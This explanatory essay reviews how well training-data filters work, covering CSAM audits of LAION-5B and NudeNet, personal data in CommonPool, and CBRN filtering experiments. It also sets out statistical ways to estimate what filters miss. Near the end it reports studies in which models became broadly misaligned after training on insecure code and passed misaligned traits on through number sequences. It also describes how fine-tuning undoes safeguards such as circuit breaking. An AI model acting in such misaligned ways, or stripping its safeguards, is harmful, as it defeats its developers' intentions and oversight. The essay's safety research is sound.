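The study found more than 3,200 suspected images, and outside organisations validated roughly 1,000 of them, TRT World reported. This count is a minimum because, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes, the researchers checked only a subset of the files. About 30% of the links they checked were dead, but the images may have been online when developers trained their models. If abuse images disappeared at the same rate as others, the original count would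 have been 43% higher.

Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably 30% to 50% higher than what he could analyse, and that his gut feeling was two to five times. He had searched where he expected to find something instead of taking a random sample, so he could not scale up his results.

### What LAION removed afterwards

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it obtained 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, along with 3,114 from Thiel. It compared them with fingerprints of its own images from early 2023, so nobody had to open a link, and removed 2,236 matching links.

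LAION calls this number a "strict upper bound" and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands of links to suspected CSAM. The figure is plausible as an upper bound on working links to images that LAION's partners knew of, since many of the 2,236 links were probably dead. It is not an upper bound on all the CSAM in the dataset, because the comparison could find only exact copies of listed images.

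LAION's own numbers show how much exact matching can miss. The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches and the Internet Watch Foundation's list produced 18, so the two lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236. The remaining 1,089 or more matched only Thiel's fingerprints. Some of these may be suspected rather than confirmed images, but LAION would have left them all in without his search.

LAION also removed about 65 million images that had unsafe scores above 0.95 and suspicious words in their text. It chose this threshold because almost all the known matches scored higher. For images on the Canadian list, this is reasonable evidence for the threshold, because LAION had compared the list with the whole dataset. Thiel's finds are weaker evidence because he started with the highest-scoring images, which introduces verification bias. LAION's page is also inconsistent, since it gives 0.95 as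 the lowest score among the matches but mentions 92 of Thiel's samples that scored lower. A stricter version of the dataset uses a threshold of 0.45 and leaves out 176 million images.

Thiel pointed out to Hendrix that when links to abuse images are removed from a public dataset, anyone could compare the old and new versions to get a list of those links. LAION removed millions of harmless links at the same time so that the difference doesn't reveal which ones were illegal. A developer that publishes the web addresses its filter removed would need a similar precaution.

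### Faces and résumés in CommonPool

Random sampling works much better for common problems. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned web images. Its makers had removed images and text that their filters flagged as pornographic or otherwise toxic. They had also run a face detector, SCRFD, so that the download program blurs faces by default. In the makers' own test, SCRFD found 90.53% of faces.

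Hong and colleagues sampled 100,000 images at random and ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on them. It found a face in 1,445 images in which SCRFD had found none. The team looked at all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854, while 357 were drawings and 234 were mistakes. Scaling the 854 up to the full dataset, they estimate that about 109 million images have unblurred faces, with a 95% interval of 100 to 119 million.

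The estimate is much firmer than Thiel's because it comes from a random sample that turned up hundreds of cases. It is still a lower bound, since it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and images in which SCRFD blurred one face but overlooked another. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, so many of the people would be hard to recognise. But 48 of the 854 images showed children who were clearly under 13, which would scale to about 6 million images in the full dataset.

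The team also searched for résumés in a random subset of 12.8 million images. A program extracted the text from each image, and a keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 were still available. After discarding illegible and obviously fake documents, the team had 805 left. It confirmed that 168 belonged to people with a public presence online, usually by finding a LinkedIn profile that matched at least three details. The subset is a thousandth of the dataset, so the full dataset would contain about 168,000 such résumés, with an interval from 136,000 to 200,000. Some of the résumés found contained passport numbers or the birth dates of the applicants' children.

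These numbers are also minimums, because a keyword search misses résumés without the keywords and the text analysis focused on English. The filters worked as designed here, since a pornography filter is not designed to remove résumés, and blurring the applicant's photograph leaves the home address readable. The team also found credit cards, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

### Abuse images in NudeNet

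NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, which researchers use to train programs that detect nudity. It had been available for download since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a 2025 audit that combined image matching with manual review. The audit found nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them showed victims the centre could identify or already knew.

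The centre looked only for abuse images it already knew about, so this count is also a minimum. According to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1349*, the makers reportedly included the images without vetting them, so no filter seems to have failed in this case.

The material made up about one image in 1,000, thousands of times the rate of confirmed CSAM in LAION-5B, although the centre counted a broader category. By the rule of three, a random sample of 3,000 images would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one such image. Checking a few thousand images could have exposed the problem years earlier, if the reviewers had recognised what they saw.

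The findings also matter for other datasets, because developers can use nudity detectors to filter them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 29 relied on the classifier or model. A developer that filters images with such a detector may have a record of everything the detector removed without knowing what data the detector was trained on.

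### Who can carry out these audits

Outsiders could check all three datasets because they were public. Thiel told Hendrix that he had expected people to treat his findings as a problem with open models, even though he could only do the study because the training data was public. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool, because companies often don't disclose their training data.

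A company could allow an elusion test without releasing its data. It would commit to the retained set, as described earlier, and the auditor would then choose documents at random and read them on the company's computers. Reading 3,000 documents would take one person little more than a week. The auditor could publish the sample size, the number of harmful documents found, the readers' error rate and the number of earlier samples without revealing the documents. A child-protection body would have to run the test for CSAM.

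Such an audit could be more complete than the public ones. LAION-5B and CommonPool are lists of links, and some of those links no longer worked when auditors checked them: about 30% of those checked in LAION-5B and 21.4% in CommonPool. A company that keeps its training files could give its auditor all of them, except any it had to delete by law.

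## What models trained on filtered data show

A developer can also judge a filter by its effect on a model. The usual method is to train one model on the unfiltered data and another on the filtered data, both from scratch, and ask them the same questions. If the filtered model does worse on questions about dangerous viruses and equally well on everything else, the filter has removed material that contributed to the other model's knowledge of those viruses.

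The comparison is fair only if the two models match in every other respect. Filtering makes a dataset smaller, and a model trained on less text usually learns less about everything. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their filtered models on a little of the data twice, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

Testing a classifier on labelled documents counts every miss equally, but a model might learn a lot from one missed virus protocol and nothing from a hundred others. Comparing a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data shows how much the misses affect what the model learns. It can also reveal gaps elsewhere in the pipeline, such as a forum archive that never went through the filter. Researchers mostly make this comparison with small models because training two models is expensive.

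### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how a team at Anthropic tried to remove information about CBRN weapons from training data. They count six ways of detecting it, which fall into five groups:

| Method | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model that has learned from labelled examples | Moderate |
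| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, checks the document against written rules | Very high |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well an ordinary model and one specialised in CBRN text predict the document | Very high |
| fastText | Looks at words and pairs of words | Very low |
| Named entities | Measures how densely listed CBRN names occur | Lowest |

The team had no labelled documents to test these on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A version of the same model that lacked the usual refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the test whose biology part O'Brien and colleagues also used.

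The team scored each method except the named-entity list by its F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *r*:

F1 = 2*Pr* / (*P* + *r*)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Since precision can't exceed 1, an F1 of 0.96 means recall was at least 0.96/1.04, or 92%. The same calculation gives at least 89% for the fine-tuned classifier.

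Running Sonnet on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier instead. It also tried running the named-entity list in parallel and adding the prompted classifier as a second step. It then trained pairs of models and compared how they answered WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

With the fine-tuned classifier alone, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing on the four-option questions gives 25%, so the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report. They give a margin of ±0.4 points for each score. If that is a standard error, the true reduction could be from about 22% to 44%. The filtered model did not do significantly worse on prose, code or general knowledge. These figures are for one of several thresholds the team tried, and choosing a threshold after seeing the scores can make a filter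 look somewhat better than it is.

If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On this assumption, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. Filtering therefore removed only about a third of what the model knew about the subject, even though the classifier caught at least 89% of the harmful test documents.

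### How the best classifier made the filter worse

Adding the prompted classifier as a second step eliminated the drop in CBRN scores that the first classifier had produced on its own. Models trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data, though the difference may be due to chance.

The test scores did not predict this result. Because of its cost, Sonnet presumably checked only documents that the fine-tuned classifier had already flagged, and selected which to remove. It had caught at least 92% of the harmful test documents. If it had done as well on the training data, the two-step filter would have removed nearly all the harmful text that the first classifier found, and the CBRN score would have fallen nearly as much as it did with the first classifier alone.

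Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cause was distribution shift, a difference between the documents a filter was tested on and those it processes in use. Their test documents were a language model's tidy answers to exam questions, whereas real training data includes papers, forum posts and badly converted PDFs. They also suspect that harm in this field is too subtle to define in a prompt, and that a classifier learns it better from examples.

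Neither explanation has been tested, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on classifier scores. A developer that published only the F1 scores would have had good reason to trust the prompted classifier most. The team also read some of the flagged documents and found that they were the kind it wanted to remove, but this checks only precision. The team had to train a model on the filtered data to discover that the second step was letting the wrong documents through.

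### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect with their filter for biothreat proxy knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and chose the amount of training so that the unfiltered model would reach 50% on the standard WMDP biology test. That target is only four percentage points above the 46% scored by always picking the longest answer.

They therefore made two harder versions. For the first, they discarded the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions, and the team measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

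| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the last phase | Multiple choice | Separate answers | Average | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 44.92% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 43.21% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 44.82% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 43.91% |
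| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 43.16% |

Filtering reduced the models' average score above chance by 59% to 67%. The filtered models still scored 9 to 12 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions, but did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They may have learned some of the knowledge from documents the filter missed, or been good at eliminating wrong options.

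The four filters differ by about one point on average, which could be due to chance in tests of this size. This partly makes up for the missing recall figure for the two-stage filter. In the last phase, the classifier kept almost half of the documents that the blocklist would have removed, and the models trained on them learned little or no extra proxy knowledge, so most of those documents were probably harmless.

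### Testing whether the knowledge is really missing

A model can also score badly because it has learned not to output information it still contains. Developers often train finished models to do this, and a little further training can undo it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore continued training their models on biothreat papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

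The researchers also trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly weakened circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions. If the knowledge had still been in the filtered models, some of it should have come back. A score that stays low after further training is better evidence that a model never learned something than a low test score alone.

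A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the prompt contains it. Models trained on filtered data did well on 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when they were given the abstract with each question. A model with a search tool could find such text itself, so removing a document from the training data doesn't prevent the model from using it.

O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering can prevent every kind of harmful behaviour. Maini and colleagues, who filtered out toxic and other harmful text, found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien's team later tested those models, filtering didn't consistently help them resist further training on harmful examples.

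Their explanation, which they present as speculation, distinguishes knowledge from propensities. A laboratory technique consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, so a model can't learn it if those documents are missing. Being abusive or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up the necessary language almost anywhere. If they are right, even a perfect log of removed toxic text would be weak evidence that the model won't produce such text.

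### Removing children from image datasets

Image generators can combine concepts they learned separately, so a model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography might produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. Thorn and others therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in pictures, using the image, the caption or both. In a sample from one dataset, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without them. On a second dataset, the highest detection rate was 92.4%.

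Filtering left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the first dataset and 519,000 in the second, LAION-Face. LAION-Face was filtered with a faster method that found 87.3% of the pictures of children, because the most accurate method would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. In the first dataset, the filter removed 27.2% of the pictures, but only about 7% showed children, so roughly three quarters of the removals were mistakes.

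Experiments with CSAM would be illegal, so the team used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the generated images. Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. At most 12 prompts were needed for a 95% chance of getting it from the filtered models, which corresponds to a success rate of about 22% per image. For LAION-Face, the maximum was nine prompts.

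Filtering out 94% of the examples of something doesn't make the model 94% worse at producing it, because the few thousand pictures that remained were enough to learn from. Creţu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with larger datasets, since a filter with the same detection rate would miss more pictures.

One test of perfect filtering used a Pokémon character that appeared only after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. The model couldn't draw the character from a description, but could after a little further training on pictures of it. Filtering was a much weaker barrier here than O'Brien and colleagues found it to be for biology, perhaps because a model needs far fewer examples to learn what one character looks like than to learn virology.

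The study uses pictures of children with glasses as a stand-in for CSAM, which limits what it can prove. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex, and that a model might be better at producing one than the other. Their findings are still good evidence that a high detection rate doesn't prove a model can't depict children.

### Filtering single words

Filtering out whole documents also leaves harmful passages in documents that look harmless overall. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites the example of OpenAI's GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. A log that classified each page by its main language would have shown almost no French in the data.

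To test token filtering, the researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They chose medicine because models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for a test to show any difference. One version of the method kept the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

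The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When the filter removed whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filter reduced scores on two medical exams to about chance, but the document-filtered model gave noticeably better answers to open questions about health.

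Classifier scores were a poor guide here too. The document classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on web pages, and the token classifier had 0.89. A reader who saw only these scores would probably have picked the document filter, which was less effective. The scores aren't comparable, because one counts documents and the other counts tokens.

The token labels were far from perfect. The researchers got them from a program that searches the internal activity of another language model for medical concepts, and their best classifier disagreed with about 11% of the labels. When they flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random to test the effect of errors, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

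One way to cope is to set the threshold so low that the filter removes nearly all medical tokens, along with many harmless ones. A large enough model can still learn most of the harmless material from what is left, though it loses some general ability. The other way is to train a strong classifier on a weak one's labels. The strong classifier outperformed the weak one on tokens, but not on whole documents.

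The random flips probably make the problem look easier than it is. A filter that misses 5% of medical tokens at random still removes most mentions of every disease, but one that doesn't recognise slang might miss the same proportion and leave every slang description of one particular drug in the data. The model could then learn about that drug almost as if there had been no filter.

### Why a low score doesn't prove clean data

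Suppose a developer reports that its filtered model scores 25% on a four-option test of dangerous biology, which is what guessing would give. The model could get this score for several reasons even if its training data contained dangerous biology.

The WMDP biology questions cover only six topics, so a model could score 25%, the level expected from guessing, after training on thousands of documents about a subject outside them, such as poisons. The test may also overstate how well the filter works. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from a collection that includes papers that the WMDP questions are based on, so the filter was particularly likely to remove the sources of the answers. Questions based on other papers would be a harder test of the filter.

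A model may also score low because it failed to learn from documents that were in its training data. Anthropic's unfiltered model trained on all the CBRN text in its dataset and still scored only 33.7%. Someone who didn't know about the experiment might have taken that score as a sign of fairly thorough filtering. Comparing the filtered model with an unfiltered twin prevents this mistake. If the twin also scores near 25%, the test provides no evidence about the filter. The token-filtering researchers gave up on exam questions for their smaller models for this reason.

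Even with a capable twin, rare material can go unnoticed. If 200 virus protocols slip through the filter, each describing a different technique, a small model trained once on each might learn none of them, while a much larger model trained on the same data might learn dozens. The size of the test also matters. On a test of 868 questions, a model that scores exactly 25% could still be able to answer up to about 4% of them without guessing.

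Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the specific claims in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false information about biological threats, expecting scores on the biothreat questions to fall further, but the scores often rose. The team suspects that the false documents made the model more familiar with biology in general, and so better at guessing which answer sounded right.

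A high score on questions about the filtered subject doesn't prove that harmful documents got through, because a model may work out the answers from harmless ones. It does show that filtering hasn't made the model ignorant of the subject. A low score is evidence of ignorance only for the questions asked and the model tested.

### Whether filtering works on the largest models

Companies can rarely afford to train their largest model both with and without filtering, so they have to extrapolate from small ones. The trend so far is encouraging, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size in the token-filtering experiments. The researchers warn that it could shrink again, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and O'Brien's had 6.9 billion.

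Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided that filtering was not the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged its main attraction, that nobody can trick or steal dangerous knowledge out of a model that doesn't have it. But he wrote that removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects, and that broader filtering had mixed results. He expected that making a model truly unhelpful for weapons work would require removing so much biology and chemistry that it would be of little use to scientists.

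Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more research with search tools. Anthropic prefers classifiers that monitor what people ask and what the model answers, partly because it can update them when someone bypasses them. Wei did not rule out filtering for other dangers, especially where the information has few legitimate uses.

Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, replied that the account was useful but left out details readers needed to judge it. Wei had not described how elaborate the filter was, whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with related harmless ones, or what kind of tests it used. It was also unclear whether the company had run all the experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones. In O'Brien's experience, replacing removed documents with general biology prevents most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

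He said his team had brought WMDP scores close to chance without much loss in college-level biology. That is accurate for the questions where the models judged each answer separately, but less so for multiple choice, where they still scored 34% to 37%. He also suggested that a company could avoid hindering science by releasing a filtered model to the public, then training a copy on the removed documents for biologists who register.

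The two may disagree less than it seems. Anthropic called a fall from 33.7% to 30.8% a success in its published study, and Wei could reasonably call the same fall a small effect. He gave no figures, so it isn't clear whether he meant that study or later work. They also concern different products. Anthropic runs its models on its own computers and can monitor every conversation, but anyone who downloads an open model can switch monitoring off, so missing knowledge is a much more valuable safeguard in open models.

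O'Brien said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to measure how the effect of filtering changes as models grow, but lacked the computing power. He hoped they could do it in 2026, and said he would be delighted if Anthropic published its own results first.

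## Why coverage of unknown categories is hard to show

An auditor can't calculate recall for a kind of harm that nobody has defined. The calculation requires knowing how many such items the original data contained and how many the filter removed, and nobody can count either without being able to tell which items belong to the category.

High scores on other categories don't fill the gap. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 documents from each of ten known categories, and the filter removes all 10,000. The collection also contains documents of an eleventh kind, which nobody has thought of:

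| Documents of the eleventh kind | Removed by the filter | Recall on the ten known categories | Recall on all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100% | 9% |

The developer's tests would give the same result in every row.

Detection scores can differ widely even between defined categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails, models that screen text for chatbots and other services, against official platform policies. For Instagram's policies, their average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

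Reading a random sample of the retained set doesn't require a list of categories, but the rule of three covers only harm that the readers recognise. If they would not recognise some kind of harm, a sample they judge clean doesn't limit how many documents of that kind remain, however large the sample is. For example, someone checking for pornography could easily overlook the résumés that Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool, because a résumé looks harmless.

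### Leaving out a known category

A developer can simulate an unknown category by leaving a known one out of the classifier's training data. With ten categories, for example, the developer trains the classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until it has left out each category once.

Classifiers can do well on categories they haven't seen. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports this for a small model that judges people's requests to chatbots.

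Suppose recall was at least 70% on all ten left-out categories. If the eleventh category is like the other ten, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven, so its chance of having the lowest recall is 1/11, or about 9%. The developer could then be about 91% confident that recall on the eleventh is at least 70%. Reaching 95% confidence would take 19 left-out categories.

Using a filter's results on listed categories to predict how it will handle an unlisted one assumes that the categories are alike. Developers list harms that are common, illegal or in the news, so a harm that nobody listed is probably different in some way. Asking a second team to write the test categories helps only to a limited extent. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose test categories were designed independently of its training categories. The training list divides sexual content by explicitness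 and the test list divides it by consent, but the two lists still cover similar areas of harm.

Testing a classifier on a category hidden from its labelled examples can also be too easy. Many classifiers start from a language model that was trained on text about the hidden category, and removing the labelled examples doesn't remove what the model learned from that text. A truly new kind of harm may be missing from the language model's training text too.

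### Comparing two filters

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two filters. Let *n*₁ be the number of harmful documents that filter A catches, *n*₂ the number that filter B catches, and *m* the number that both catch. If the filters make their mistakes independently, B catches the same share of A's documents as of all *N* harmful documents:

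*m* / *n*₁ = *n*₂ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose filter A catches 800 harmful documents and filter B catches 600, including 480 that A also catches. The estimated total of harmful documents is 800 × 600 / 480, or 1,000. Together the filters catch 920 different documents, so about 80 remain.

If the data also contained 1,000 virus protocols written in slang that neither filter recognises, none of the three counts would change. The estimate of the residual would still be 80, but the true number would be 1,080. If what the filters miss overlaps only partly, the estimate is still too low, but by less. When both filters tend to catch the same easy documents, *m* is larger than it would be by chance, which makes the estimated total too low.

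False alarms can instead make the estimate too high. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the Dolma classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity Check flagged 2,155, with about 948 in common. The formula gives a total of about 6,000 toxic sentences, over 2,000 more than the two classifiers flagged between them. If many of the flagged sentences were harmless and the classifiers made different mistakes, that total is too high because the overlap is too small. People therefore have to confirm that the flagged items are harmful before using the formula.

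The method works best with filters that have little in common, such as a hash list and a classifier. Even very different filters may miss the same content when it belongs to a category that nobody has defined, because their developers worked from the same list of harms.

### Estimating how much harm is of an unseen kind

The Good–Turing estimate uses the kinds of harm that turn up only once to estimate the chance that the next harmful document will be of a kind not yet seen. Suppose an auditor draws documents at random, finds *n* harmful ones and sorts them by kind, and *k* of them are the only example of their kind. If the auditor sets aside one of the *n* at random, the chance that its kind is missing from the rest is *k*/*n*. The chance that the next harmful document will be of a new kind is roughly the same.

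If the auditor finds 200 harmful documents and six kinds appear only once, about 3% of all harmful documents belong to unseen kinds. In a retained set with 400,000 harmful documents, that would be 12,000 documents, which could all be of one kind or of hundreds.

The sample has to be random. Documents that a classifier flagged mostly belong to kinds it already detects, so a sample of them would make unseen kinds look rarer than they are. Random sampling is slow, however. If one retained document in 1,000 is harmful, finding 200 harmful documents means reading about 200,000 in total, which would take about 3,300 hours at a minute each.

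The estimate also depends on how finely the auditor divides the documents into kinds. If the auditor sorts the 200 documents only into "biology", "chemistry" and "weapons", each group will have many documents and the estimate will be zero. Sorting the same documents by organism and technique might produce 40 groups with one document each, for an estimate of 20%.

Finally, the reader has to notice that a document is a new kind. *ProGuard* (2025) tested whether AI models can do this by deleting half the categories from several lists of harms, giving the models unsafe text and images, and asking whether each item fitted any remaining category. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores between 15 and 43 out of 100, depending on the list. It tended to put new items into an existing category, which would make the Good–Turing estimate too low. A model trained for the task scored 57 to 68. The test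 was easier than an audit, because the models didn't have to find the unsafe items among millions of harmless ones.

### Paying people to find mistakes

An auditor can also pay people to look for documents that the filter gets wrong. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tried this in *Beat the Machine* (2011) on two web-page classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They estimated that hate speech made up less than 0.1% of pages. If a classifier catches 95% of it, a reader has to check about 20,000 random pages to find one it missed.

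Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, submitted web addresses they thought the classifier would get wrong, and trusted judges checked the submissions. In an early version, the workers mostly sent harmless pages the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers therefore made the search for missed pages a separate task. They also paid more for mistakes the classifier was confident about, up to 50 cents each.

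Of the pages that workers submitted for the hate speech classifier, 27% had been misclassified, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's scores. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the mistakes that the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, so an auditor who read only borderline documents would have missed them.

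Attenberg and colleagues report that the mistakes formed coherent groups that the classifier had missed entirely, so a few examples could reveal a larger gap. Google researchers ran a similar public contest for image classifiers in 2020, described in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*.

Reading 20,000 pages at one minute each takes 333 hours, so paying 50 cents per confirmed mistake is very cheap, even with the judges' wages included. But a paid search only finds examples of mistakes, so it can't give their total number. The 27% is a share of what the workers chose to submit and doesn't measure how much hate speech the classifier missed.

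The workers also had a definition of hate speech to work from, so they could recognize it even when the targets were unexpected, such as people with dwarfism. If an auditor offered money for "anything harmful that nobody has listed", the judges would have no definition to check the claims against. The offer might still turn up something new, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that no such content was there.

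### Filtering the same data again

Young, in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes repeating the filtering. The developer trains a model on the data and has it score every document against a written standard. It then removes documents that score above a threshold, trains a new model on the rest and starts again. If each round removes a share *p* of the harmful content still in the data, the share left after *n* rounds is:

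(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 80%, three rounds would leave 0.8% of the harmful content. The argument is entirely theoretical, and Young calls on researchers with enough computing power to test it.

The obvious objection is that the first round removes the easy cases and later rounds remove a smaller share. Young replies that repetition would still help. If the first round caught 80% and the second caught half of the rest, only 10% would be left. This is a good reply for harm that is merely difficult to detect, but not for harm that the model misses in every round. If a share *b* of the harmful content is in such a blind spot, the share left is:

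*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

The second part shrinks towards zero, but *b* stays the same. Suppose a collection has 1,000 harmful documents, of which 100 are in the blind spot, and each round removes 80% of the others that are left. The first round removes 720 documents, or 72% of the total. Someone who expected every round to remove 72% would be badly wrong by the fifth:

| Round | Harmful documents removed | Expected to remain | Actually remaining |
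|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 280 | 280 |
| 2 | 144 | 78 | 136 |
| 3 | 29 | 22 | 107 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 101 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 100 |

The log would show removals falling almost to zero, as they would if the data were nearly clean.

Young also proves that the process must end with a collection in which every document passes the final model's filter. The proof requires only that filtering never adds documents, so it also covers a filter that removes nothing and stops after one round. Young acknowledges that the result guarantees consistency between the model and its data, but not agreement with human values.

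Retraining could in principle shrink the blind spot, since each round uses a new model. Young suggests that a model trained on cleaner text might detect harmful text more easily, but concedes that it might instead lose the ability to recognise it. The second outcome seems more likely for technical subjects, because a model trained on less text about viruses will probably be worse at recognising a virus protocol written in slang.

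### Harm that no single document contains

Every method so far looks for harmful documents, but harm can also come from a combination of harmless ones. Young's example is a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial that together make a dangerous synthesis possible. Repeated filtering could make such combinations harder to find, because it removes the obvious cases and leaves text that looks harmless on its own.

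In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that is missing from its training data. They replaced the names of five cities, including Paris, with labels such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on about 25,000 statements of the distances and directions between these cities and known ones. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers slightly altered the distances so that the model couldn't rely on memorised figures.

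The model was trained on distances between "City 50337" and other cities, and never saw it linked to Paris or France. It still answered questions about the city's country and food correctly more often than the baseline did. In this experiment, the city's name stands for a dangerous fact that a developer has filtered out. A filter could remove every statement that identified the city as Paris and still leave the distances, none of which looks sensitive.

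The fine-tuning data contained only the hints, about 5,000 statements per city, so they were much more concentrated than anything on the web. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models and complex patterns. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so the problem may grow as models improve.

O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that their filtered models did not piece together much of the missing biothreat knowledge from what remained in the training data. The models were trained on plenty of general biology but did no better than chance when they had to judge answers to the biothreat questions separately. Their scores should have been higher if they had filled in much of the gap. A much larger model might do so, and Creţu and colleagues' experiments showed that image generators can already combine concepts.

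Later work has found that models can also infer behaviour from their training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites a model that described itself as risky after researchers fine-tuned it to choose risky options. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this and the city experiment as showing the same ability to infer a common pattern from many examples.

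Training examples can change a model's behavior well beyond their own subject. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to give bird names from the 19th century and then generally behaved as if it were living in that century. A list of old bird names contains nothing that a filter for harmful content is designed to remove. The paper also cites models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, meaning they acted against their developers' intentions in many areas.

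### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In those cases, a person who read all the training examples together might notice the pattern. But in subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment in which Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted any output that referred to owls and fine-tuned a copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour also spread through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

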